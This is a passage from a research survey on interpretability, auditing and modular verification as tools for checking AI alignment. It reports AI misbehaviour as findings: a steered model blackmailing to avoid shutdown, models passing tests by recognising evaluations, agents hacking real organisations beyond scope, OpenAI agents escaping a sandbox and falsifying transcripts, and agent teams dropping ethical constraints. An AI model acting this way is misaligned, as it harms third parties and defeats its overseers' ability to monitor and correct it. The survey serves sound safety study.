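The descriptions may still be false. The training reward depends on the rebuilt vector, so the two copies could learn a code in which "the user is a nurse" stands for the vector that means "the user is a doctor". The reconstruction would then be perfect, but the description would mislead an auditor. yogesh similarly objects in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that the describing model can hallucinate the thoughts an auditor wants to monitor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training does not explicitly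 reward faithful descriptions, but they found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they checked their main findings with independent methods.

### Comparing a model with its earlier self

In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap tried a simpler source of evidence, the model's own neurons. An auditor who has a model from both before and after fine-tuning can compare the two versions neuron by neuron. Shone and Dunlap did this for models with planted backdoors (hidden responses to a trigger), models with emergent misalignment, and models that had undergone subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though those outputs contain no mention of it. They identified neurons behind the trained behaviour and built auditing methods that find the behaviour from the weights.

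Working from the weights is an advantage when triggers are rare, because the auditor doesn't need to come across the trigger first. But the method requires an earlier version of the model that lacks the problem, and if an aim formed during the original training, there may be no such version.

Neurons did less well as detectors of harmful text. They generally outperformed searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This is unsurprising, since a classifier learns from examples of what it should catch and can combine information from many neurons. Neurons need no labelled examples, so they are most useful when an auditor has no examples of a problem, though someone must still have thought to describe it.

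### Knowledge that seemed to be gone

Their case study on unlearning comes closest to testing a claim of absence. Unlearning is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, in this case knowledge about hacking. Developers usually check it with multiple-choice questions, and some of the unlearned models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. *Anthropic Exposes AI's Fake Forgetting*, a report on the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), describes a different test, in which the researchers compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the four answers instead of asking for a letter. In this test, 14 of 23 unlearned models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

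Examining the neurons showed how the training had hidden the knowledge. Some methods had installed something like a backdoor that disrupted the model's computation when it processed text about cybersecurity. Others let the model work out the answer but suppressed it in the last layers, partly by making some always-active neurons 3 to 50 times stronger. In several models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons made some of the right answers rank first again. For two of the methods, removing a single direction from the activations raised the share of right answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

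So passing the usual test did not show that the knowledge was gone. A better behavioural test could detect it, because the probabilities of the answers are outputs, but explaining the result required examining the neurons. The results also do not show that the other nine models had forgotten anything, since their knowledge might be recoverable in some way that nobody tried. Deeb and Roger had found in 2024 that fine-tuning an unlearned model on some of the supposedly deleted facts could restore its accuracy on other, unrelated ones to 88% of the original level.

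### Two features about desperation

An auditor who finds a suspicious feature still has to work out whether it affects what the model does. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives an example with two features that both seem to represent the word "green". The model answers "green" when asked for the color of grass. Suppressing one feature changes the answer to "red", while suppressing the other has no effect. The second feature matters for the codes that represent green on web pages.

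The researchers collected ten groups of three to five features like these. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely each was to be the one that mattered. On their scale, 0 means the right feature always came first, and random guessing would give 0.5. With only the texts that most strongly activated each feature, Opus scored 0.457, barely better than guessing. Adding a list of the later features each one connects to improved the score to 0.381, and adding the words each feature promotes brought it to 0.355.

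The same difficulty arose in a blackmail test, in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognised the test and refused to take part. Strengthening one of several features related to desperation made it resort to blackmail, while strengthening the others had no effect. An auditor who monitored one of the others could see no warning before the model acted. The connections between features again helped to identify the one that mattered, because it led to features for acting on desperation, while the others led to features for discussing it.

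### What internal evidence contributes before release

Laboratories now use evidence from inside models in pre-release audits, mostly to find out whether a model recognises that it is being tested. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model had become much better at recognising evaluations and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

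This is probably the best example so far of an interpretability tool correcting a safety test on a commercial model. The experiment shows that the original 0% depended on the model recognising the test. But 8% is not the model's true rate of misalignment. Steering only partly removed the awareness, so the rate without any awareness might be higher. Steering also changes the model, and could cause some bad behaviour by itself.

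In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, natural language autoencoders revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so in its answers or written reasoning. These tools help with the problem that Santos-Grueiro formalised because they add information beyond inputs and outputs, but only if they detect the model's belief.

### A low risk, mostly for another reason

A laboratory has to combine evidence of this kind with everything else it knows. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is the most detailed public attempt to do this. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report is 186 pages long, and in it Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

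One of its central claims is that severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic doesn't know about, is very unlikely. Four arguments support this claim, based on experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment, how Anthropic trained the current models, and the results of its alignment assessment. Anthropic judges that two of the arguments make such misalignment "unlikely" and the other two make it only "somewhat unlikely".

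Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. If each divides the odds of misalignment by three, four independent arguments divide them by 81. But if all four would fail for the same reason, together they might lower the odds little more than one would. A model's ability to recognise tests could be such a reason, since it could distort both the current assessment and the assessments of earlier models. The report lists higher evaluation awareness than expected as one of its limitations.

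In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a critical assessment by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the internal version of the report led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

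The review was fairly light and relied only on the internal report, so METR checked Anthropic's argument but did not audit the models. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but made no redactions. The verdict matters because limited capability is only a temporary reason to consider models safe. As models improve, a laboratory will instead need evidence about what they aim to do, and METR found Anthropic's evidence on this inadequate.

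### Incidents that nobody planted

By then, models had caused real incidents during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts, and the fourth incident turned up only when staff were assembling material for METR.

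Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in which Claude Mythos 5 had internet access by design. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

Anthropic's interpretability team has since put considerable work into explaining such incidents. A transcript may not show whether a model knew that its targets were real, because that depends on the model's internal state. But Anthropic found the four incidents by searching records of what the models had done, so interpretability helped more to investigate known problems than to discover them.

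Sometimes investigators have no access to a model's internals. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) points out that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had to work mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and could not run the main model. The agents had looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts, and METR found small successful changes in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Henry concludes that the model only looked unreadable because nobody had read its activations. This somewhat overstates what current tools can do, since they still work poorly on long tasks carried out by agents, as Henry also notes. But the incident shows why investigators want evidence that a model can't edit as easily as its transcripts.

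### Two laboratories change course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. In the new approach, which Nanda and colleagues call pragmatic, they choose a problem that matters for safety, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest method first. Their prime example is the steering of Sonnet 4.5. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) stressed that steering, a simple method, had worked better than more complex ones.

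Their main regret concerned sparse autoencoders, which they had spent much of 2024 improving. They had measured progress by how accurately a short list of features could reconstruct activations, but could not say how much accuracy they needed or what a smaller error would let them do. They learned more from practical tasks. They had predicted that detectors built on these features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Results on unlearning were also poor, although the features did help researchers make unexpected discoveries.

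Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, summarised his view as that the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead. The team was more cautious in its own statement, and accepted that full reverse-engineering might still work with more time. One critic replied in the comments that the most important discoveries rarely come from people who can explain in advance how their work will be useful, and gave Newton and Darwin as examples. Another commenter answered that most progress comes from small steps, which can reduce risk substantially without solving alignment. The critic has a point about verification, because measurable tasks reward finding something, and it is much harder to design one that rewards establishing that nothing is there.

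Anthropic's team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team had historically focused mainly on understanding models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. It now prioritises work that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring models for misaligned thoughts that they don't express and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

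Part of the reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming less reliable as evidence. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops. Evidence from inside the models is therefore becoming more necessary, even as both laboratories give less priority to the complete account that might support a claim of absence.

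The wider field has not settled on one aim. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey led by Oxford researchers, examines whether understanding how models work makes them safer. It classes pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as two of six research orientations, and lists false confidence from partial understanding among the field's risks.

### Most problems, out of how many?

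In 2025, Amodei had set out a more ambitious goal for Anthropic, that interpretability would "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also expected something like a brain scan for AI within five to ten years, with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Detecting such problems did not require a complete inventory of a model's features. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thought that even a small model might have a billion or more, so the known features could be about 3% of the total or less.

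The tools have improved a great deal since then, but nobody can check whether they detect most problems, because nobody knows how many there are. Auditing games can't settle this because they measure detection only of planted problems. If auditors find 50 of 56 planted problems, their detection rate is 89% for problems like those 56. AuditBench showed that the rate changes with how researchers plant a behaviour, so there is little reason to expect it to hold for behaviours nobody planted.

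Planted problems are probably easier to find than natural ones. Somebody had to think of them, so an auditor could usually think of them too. They often come from brief extra training, which may leave a more concentrated trace than an aim that developed gradually alongside everything else the model learned. Auditors in a game also know that there is something to find, so they keep looking, whereas in an ordinary audit they have to decide when to stop. A game in which every model has a problem can't be used to measure how often auditors would raise a false alarm about a sound one.

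The difference between planted and natural problems can change an audit's conclusion. In the earlier example, a clean result from the detector lowered the chance of misalignment from 10% to about 1.2%. If the detector catches 90% of planted problems but just 30% of natural ones, the same result lowers the chance to only about 7.6%.

Ecologists face a similar problem when they count animals they can't all see, and one of their methods seems to offer a way out. Suppose one team finds 20 problems in a model, a second team finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's problems, so we might guess that it found half of all problems, which gives a total of

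$$\frac{20 \times 15}{10} = 30$$

The teams have found 25 different problems between them. If they search independently and every problem is equally easy to find, the estimated total is 30, so about five have not been found. If the model had another 100 problems that neither team's tools could detect, neither the lists nor the estimate would change.

Anthropic's search for cybersecurity incidents has the same limitation. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts. A first filter passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for review. The scan found all four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. This is reassuring, but a scan that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew what the four looked like when it designed the scan, and the filter selected transcripts with signs of internet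 access, so the scan could have missed a different kind of misbehaviour.

Researchers could get a better estimate by testing their tools on natural problems after the fact. For example, they could give auditors a model that had caused an incident, mixed in with models that had not, and see whether the auditors pick it out without being told which one it is. However, these tests could only include problems that someone had already discovered by other means.

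## How would modularity change the verification problem?

Auditors can't tell how much they have missed, partly because they never finish searching any one part of a model. In a modular network, they might be able to finish searching one part before moving on to the next. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) is the classic account of why separate parts make a system easier to understand. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions among its parts are weak but not negligible.

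Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. Thick walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, temperatures even out within each room in a few hours but take days to even out between rooms. Each room behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run it depends on the other rooms only through their overall temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough to predict what happens. Simon suspected that complex systems without this kind of structure may largely escape human understanding, because nobody could keep track of all the interactions.

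But the effects of weak links can build up over many steps. Suppose two rooms start 20 degrees apart, and at each step each room moves towards the other by 0.1% of the difference. After ten steps they are still 19.6 degrees apart, but after 1,000 steps they are only 2.7 degrees apart. An AI agent may work for thousands of steps, so weak links between its parts could add up in the same way. Weak links can also matter more in networks than in buildings, because a small signal can push a neuron over its threshold and have a large effect. Near-decomposability makes a system's usual behaviour easier to understand, but a verifier needs firm limits on how much each part can affect the others.

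### Proving one part at a time

Computer scientists set such limits with assume-guarantee reasoning. They prove that each part of a system keeps a promise as long as its neighbours keep theirs, and then combine the proofs. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010), in *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods*, write {*f*} *M* {*g*} for the claim that part *M* guarantees *g* whenever *f* holds. The simplest rule for two connected parts is:

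$$\{f\}\,M_1\,\{h\} \ \text{ and } \ \{h\}\,M_2\,\{g\} \quad \Rightarrow \quad \{f\}\,M_1 \parallel M_2\,\{g\}$$

For example, *f* might limit the readings a sensor can send to a filter, *h* might limit how fast the filter's output can change, and *g* might limit the speed of a motor that the output controls. The promise *h* connects the two proofs, so each proof only has to cover one part.

Checking each part separately can take far less work than checking the whole system at once. Suppose a system has ten parts with 1,000 possible states each. Together they have 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, joint states, which would take about 30 trillion years to check at a billion checks per second. Now suppose the parts form a chain, and each receives one of ten possible messages from the part before it. Checking that each part meets its specification for every combination of state and message takes 10 × 1,000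 × 10 = 100,000 checks, or a ten-thousandth of a second at the same rate.

The saving depends on the interface, meaning the set of signals through which one part can affect another:

| What each part receives | Possible messages | Cases to check |
|---|---|---|
| One of ten messages | 10 | 10⁵ |
| The full state of one other part | 1,000 | 10⁷ |
| The full states of two others | 10⁶ | 10¹⁰ |
| The full states of five others | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁹ |
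| The full states of all nine others | 10²⁷ | 10³¹ |

In the last row, checking the parts separately takes ten times as much work as checking the whole system, because the checker goes through every joint state once for each part.

The interfaces in a neural network are usually very wide. A computer can easily try all 65,536 values of a single 16-bit number, but three such numbers have about 280 trillion combinations. If the layers of a transformer communicate through a residual stream of 4,096 such numbers, the number of possible messages is almost 20,000 digits long. A verifier would have to reason about whole ranges of messages at once, as in bound propagation, and would get looser bounds than if it could check each message. Calling each layer a module would therefore not help much, since modules would need to exchange far less information than layers do now.

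### Finding the promises

Besides narrow interfaces, a checker needs a property that can be tested on one module alone. Simon's comparison of two safes, described in course notes on *The Architecture of Complexity*, illustrates this. Each safe has ten dials with 100 settings. In the first, a thief can only try complete combinations and needs about 5 × 10¹⁹ attempts on average. In the second, each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, so the thief needs about 50 attempts per dial, or 500 in total. The dials are equally separate in both safes, but only in the second can the thief tell when a single dial is right. If a model's misalignment shows only in what all the modules do together, separating them won't make it easier to find.

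Namjoshi and Trefler show that the promises only have to mention the signals that pass between parts, but that suitable promises can be difficult to find. They prove that suitable promises always exist for a chain, but the promises in their proof describe everything the earlier parts can do, so using them would save no work. *You assume, we guarantee*, an early report on using the method in practice, similarly found that there were no instant solutions and that success depended critically on constructing good simplified versions of the parts.

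Parts that influence each other need more care. *Decomposing refinement proofs using assume-guarantee reasoning* describes the usual approach, in which engineers check part A on the assumption that part B behaves correctly, and check B on the assumption that A does. If they do this carelessly, they can prove something false. Suppose each of two parts copies whatever the other is sending at that moment. Each is harmless if the other is, but both could send harmful messages forever. In a sound version, engineers check that each part starts out harmless, and that it stays harmless at each step if the other was harmless at all earlier steps. Verifying language models also requires this version, because every token a model writes becomes part of its next input.

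So far, researchers have mostly applied these ideas to systems in which a whole neural network is a single part. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes giving each component a contract, such as a bound on the error of a vision system's estimates. A planner can then rely on that bound without anyone having to analyse the planner and vision system together. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) starts from a safety property of the complete machine and derives what the network must guarantee. Engineers can use the same specification to train the network, verify it, and reason about the rest of the machine. The paper identifies only one earlier attempt to verify such systems in this way. Dividing up the inside of a network would be harder, since nobody designed its parts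 or specified what they must guarantee.

### What an alignment check would gain

If a language model had real modules and did all its long-term planning in one of them, an inspector could concentrate on that module and record every signal that enters or leaves it. The inspector would also need to know that no other module plans, which is another claim of absence. But the absence of a connection is much easier to establish than the absence of a feature. Small weights don't rule out influence, but if every weight on every path from one module to another is exactly zero, the first module cannot influence the second on any input, and anyone can confirm this by reading the weights.

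Ablation, or switching off a component, would also be easier to interpret because it would no longer damage several functions at once. If a module has one function and a narrow interface, an inspector can replace its output with a neutral signal and attribute the change in the network's behavior to the loss of that function. The neutral signal must be one the other modules normally receive, or they might malfunction for an unrelated reason. The inspector could also misread the result if another module has the same function, as in the networks that learned addition twice.

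A third advantage is that people could test a description of one module without understanding the others. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) discusses a demanding standard, by which someone understands a part if they can describe its inputs, outputs and workings accurately enough to replace it with an artificial substitute. In the chain of ten parts, a tester could compare a part with its substitute on all 10,000 combinations of state and message.

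One proposal would automate this. Developers would add a penalty during training that favours dense connections within modules and sparse ones between them, then have a second language model describe each module in plain English. The proposal assumes that people could understand any small network given enough time, and that a capable language model could therefore do so too. This is plausible, since AI agents already describe single neurons fairly well. But if each description has a 99% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all the descriptions of 100 modules are right is only 37%. The describing model might also misunderstand the same kind of module every time.

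Modules would be most useful when developers update a model. If an update changes one part of the chain and that part still meets its original specification, only 10,000 of the 100,000 cases need checking again. Simon makes a related point with a story about two watchmakers. One builds watches from stable groups of ten pieces, while the other's unfinished watches fall apart whenever he is interrupted. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption as each piece goes in, the second watchmaker takes thousands of times as long to finish a watch of 1,000 pieces. A checker whose results become invalid at every update would likewise have to keep starting over. However, ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, so developers would have to freeze the other modules to keep the old results valid.

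### Would people understand the modules?

All of this depends on whether people can understand what is inside a module. Training can easily make a network more modular by a numerical measure such as the normalised cut, but sceptics see no particular reason why this should produce parts that make sense to people. The best division by that measure might group half of the model's arithmetic with half of its French because the two happen to be strongly connected. Supporters think that at least some important processes, such as planning, probably follow clear algorithms, and that understanding the first few modules would tell researchers what the signals entering the later ones mean.

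The two sides also disagree about whether a laptop is an encouraging example. No single person understands everything that happens between a laptop's transistors and a web page on its screen. Supporters reply that nobody has to, because different people at the companies that make laptops understand different levels and can rely on one another. This reply works well for a machine that people built in stages from parts they already understood. It works less well for a network trained all at once, which is more like a finished laptop given to nineteenth-century scientists.

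Developers could build AI in stages and understand each module before using it in a larger one, but they would probably fall behind competitors who train everything together. As a compromise, they could train a moderately capable model in the usual way, work out what its modules do, and reuse them in the next model.

The other main disagreement is about cost. In the best case, a model with twice as many modules takes twice as much work to understand, but the total also depends on how much work a small model takes. By one rough estimate, researchers spent about ten person-years, worth $2.5 million, on understanding an image classifier that costs about $50 to train, or 50,000 times the training cost. AI agents have probably made this work much cheaper since then. They help less when a model is better than humans at something, because it may use concepts that nobody has yet, and this problem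 grows as models become more capable. Modules would help researchers locate such concepts, but researchers would still have to learn them.

### Safe parts in an unsafe whole

Even if we fully understood every part of a network, we might not understand the whole. Engineers understand transistors, how to build a processor from them, and how to program a neural network to run on it, but they still don't understand what the trained network does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that we already fully know each part of a network, in the sense of knowing its weights and arithmetic, and warn that low-level explanations may not lead to higher-level ones.

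Similarly, modules that are safe on their own can be unsafe together. Suppose one module writes accurate summaries of any file, and another sends any text to any address in the user's instructions. Both work as specified, but together they can send a company's secrets to a stranger. Inspecting smaller pieces wouldn't help, just as watching each transistor wouldn't reveal that a computer is running malicious software.

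Assume-guarantee reasoning can still prove a whole system safe from guarantees about its parts, but they have to be the right guarantees. The summary module was guaranteed to be accurate and the sending module was guaranteed to deliver messages, and "company secrets stay private" doesn't follow from those two guarantees. A proof would need guarantees that the summary module marks private content and that the sending module doesn't send it. People build very complicated systems this way, so the objection doesn't show that safe composition is impossible. But someone has to start from a property of the whole system and work out what each part must guarantee, and for alignment, nobody has yet written down that property.

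### The microprocessor experiment

Jonas and Kording applied popular neuroscience methods to a computer processor, as if it were a brain, to test how well the methods work on a machine that really is modular. They simulated the 3,510-transistor processor of an early Atari game console running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They knew all the wiring and could record or change anything in the simulation.

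The researchers first removed transistors one at a time. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on the three games, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three from starting. Removing some of the rest stopped only one game. These transistors perform simple operations, such as adding bits, that a particular game happens to need, so they aren't "Donkey Kong transistors". The activity of other transistors closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, though they had no direct role in setting it.

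Methods that looked at larger areas did a little better. One technique, used to find which areas influence each other, correctly detected that the chip's registers, which are small stores of data, affect its accumulator, which holds results. But in one game it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Another method summarised the activity of all the transistors as a few underlying signals, and some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory. None of the methods recovered the hierarchy of parts that electrical engineering students learn.

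This is good evidence that modularity alone doesn't make a system easy to understand. But the failure is partly due to the experiment. Starting a game uses many parts of the chip at once, and Jonas and Kording suggest that they would have learned more from removing transistors if the chip had been repeating a single operation. Interpretability researchers can often choose such narrow tasks. They also have newer tools, though they still use ablation and look for correlated activity.

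Engineers have the knowledge that was missing in the chip example. They have a name for each module and know how its outputs depend on its inputs. This lets them prove properties of a design as well as understand it. *Decomposing refinement proofs using assume-guarantee reasoning* goes step by step through a proof that a processor design correctly carries out its instruction set. The prover can find out what the modules are and what they should do from the design and the instruction set. Training a network to be modular would produce modules without that documentation.

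### Separate models joined by text

Developers already build one kind of modular AI system, in which several models with different roles send each other messages. The boundaries between the models are clear, and people can read the messages that cross them. But the interface is not narrow, because a 1,000-token message drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can take 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ forms, and nobody can check a model's response to all of them. Dividing the work among several models also doesn't make the inside of each model easier to understand.

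These systems provide a direct test of whether a system made of aligned parts is itself aligned. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of the same model on 12 tasks that set business goals against ethical ones. Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 met the business goals better but followed Anthropic's published guidelines less closely. When a manager divided up a task, ethical constraints tended to be lost unless they were written into the smaller tasks. In a simulated consultancy, some agents raised ethical concerns by email, but the other agents ignored the concerns and then stopped emailing the agents who had raised them.

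The gap nearly closed with Claude Opus 4.5 in two of three settings, and GPT models showed no consistent gap. But *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up in November, found that a more capable model can still have a large gap. In the study, one manager and eight programmers, all copies of the same model, built a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. It was impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation,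 the same model had a gap of only 3 points, the smallest of any model. A team's behavior on one task is therefore a poor guide to its behavior on another, even when the model is the same.

Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent does its own job and leaves the safety of the whole to someone else. Teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it missed sick patients, and to fix it when they did notice. The safety gap averaged 24 points across all five models and fell to about 4 once the researchers controlled for these three behaviours. This statistical adjustment doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap, and the explanation worked less well for the news task.

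The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and put one agent in charge of the safety of the finished program. In assume-guarantee terms, this added a guarantee for the whole program, where the team had previously had guarantees only for its parts. It also made the team less modular, because the agent in charge of safety could change any file, including those written by other agents.

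The way models are connected can matter as much as the models themselves. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that outcomes varied widely with the order in which agents took their turns, even though every agent had instructions to follow the same standards. Developers may also replace the text between models with learned connections that pass activations directly, and people can't read those activations. *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that such connections can substantially change how a system responds to harmful requests, even when the models stay the same and the connections are trained only on harmless tasks. Retraining only the connections made the system less likely to comply with harmful requests, but sometimes also made it worse at its work.

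## Can networks be trained to be modular, and at what price?

Dividing work among several models leaves each one as hard to interpret as before, so some researchers try to make a single network modular while it trains. They have penalised connections between parts, forced most weights to zero, chosen which weights learn from which data, and built separate parts into the architecture. Few experiments have directly tested whether the resulting networks are easier to check than ordinary ones, which is what matters for verification.

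### Penalising connections between groups

The simplest method adds a term to the training loss. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, divided the inputs and outputs of a layer into *k* groups of equal size and measured how much of the layer's squared weight stays within a group:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{\text{same group}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{\text{all}} W_{ij}^2}$$

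In a layer with no structure, *C* is about 1/*k*. They then trained networks to minimise the usual loss minus λ*C*, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The normalised cut was used to look for groups in networks that were already trained, whereas here the groups are chosen arbitrarily in advance and training adjusts the weights to fit them.

In Pythia-70m, a small language model, two rounds of fine-tuning raised *C* for four groups from 0.24, about chance, to 0.97. But three quarters of the possible connections run between groups, and at 0.97 these are still typically about a ninth as strong as those inside groups. An inspector therefore couldn't rule out that one group influences another. The penalty also covered only the MLP layers, so attention could still carry information between groups.

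The benefits for interpretation were mixed. In an image classifier with 271,424 weights, the researchers deleted every weight the network didn't need to recognise one kind of object. On average, the remaining circuit was 61% larger in the ordinary network than in the modular one. The penalty acted directly on only 1,024 weights, or 0.4% of the total, so training must have reorganised the rest.

An early version of the paper's abstract said that modular models learn "different, disjoint, and smaller circuits". The latest version still finds smaller circuits, but concludes that the modules "do not yield the interpretability benefits that were expected". When the researchers trained a Gemma model on chemistry questions, its modules did not specialise by topic. The modular model also performed worse, although the paper's conclusion reports no loss of performance. The GPT-2 results are hard to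 use because the paper interprets the same figures in two ways. The main text says that most examples depend on one or two particular modules, while an appendix says that most modules are sufficient on their own. The method therefore produces modules in the weights, but nobody has shown that they perform separate functions in a language model.

### One module per direction

A penalty on the length of connections has worked better, though only in very small networks. Liu, Gan and Tegmark introduced this method in 2023 as brain-inspired modular training. They gave each neuron a position, charged more for longer connections, and sometimes swapped neurons when this lowered the total charge. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, applied it to agents that learn by reinforcement, meaning trial and error with rewards. Their penalty was

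$$\lambda \sum_{i,j} \log\big(1 + (d_{ij} - d_s)\,|w_{ij}|\big)$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two neurons and $d_s$ is a constant slightly below the shortest distance. Weight decay favours spreading a signal over several connections, but the logarithm does the opposite. If the distance factor is 1, a single weight of 1 costs 0.69 and two weights of 0.5 cost 0.81.

The agents moved around tiny grids, where they had to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles, or go to the correct one of two keys. Their networks had two hidden layers of 32 neurons. As the penalty increased, the networks split into one module for each axis of movement. An algorithm then detected the modules by finding groups of neurons that were strongly connected and had similar activity.

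To find out what a module did, the researchers disabled it by setting all its parameters to −50. These are the results for one agent in the task with two keys:

| Module disabled | Moves up or down | Moves left or right | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 49% | 94% |
| Up/down | 2% | 98% | 35% |
| Left/right | 97% | 3% | 39% |

This is close to the double dissociation that Saha and colleagues looked for, and it needs no special coordinates. With a weaker penalty, the modules separated less cleanly. Disabling one module cut up-and-down moves by 91%, but disabling the other cut left-and-right moves by only 42%.

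At the penalty strength where modules first appeared, success fell by 11–13% in the obstacle tasks and by less than 1% in the key task. Training also took 17% longer. With stronger penalties, agents in the obstacle tasks relied more and more on the position of the goal and eventually ignored the obstacles. Such a network is easier to interpret, but it no longer contains the information needed to avoid collisions.

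### A shortcut in Pong

The same study gives the most direct evidence that this kind of training can expose a wrong aim. Soligo and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game Pong. An agent trained with the penalty could win every game using 37 parameters, compared with 435 in the ordinary network. The researchers could see from the remaining connections that the agent relied heavily on the position of its opponent's paddle. That position was a good clue to where the ball was because the opponent always followed the ball, but the agent would fail against an opponent with a different strategy. The lay summary of *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* describes the agent as having learned "an incorrect proxy rather than the real task". When the researchers removed the opponent's position from the inputs and retrained, agents could still win every game.

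This success is limited. The network had a single module because a paddle moves along only one axis, so the small number of connections, rather than modularity, exposed the flaw. The researchers also knew what to look for, because Delfosse and colleagues had reported the same flaw in 2024. The network had only six inputs, each with an obvious meaning. A language model that learned to seek approval instead of helping might have no single input that reveals the mistake or that developers could remove.

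Soligo and colleagues suggest that engineers could formally verify such modules one at a time, but they did not try it. Their grid-world networks have 64 hidden neurons, fewer than the 300 in each aircraft network that Katz and colleagues tested in 2017, so a verifier might not need the modules. Showing that modules help would require a network too large to verify whole.

### Forcing most weights to zero

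In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. Their sparsest models kept about one weight in a thousand, so each neuron could read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task they fixed as many components as possible at their average activation, which left the smallest circuit that could still do the task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same training loss.

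In the quotation-mark circuit, one neuron detects an opening mark and another represents whether it is single or double. An attention head then copies the type of mark to the end of the string. The components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses 9 of them. An inspector could plausibly look through the other 32 to see what else the components do.

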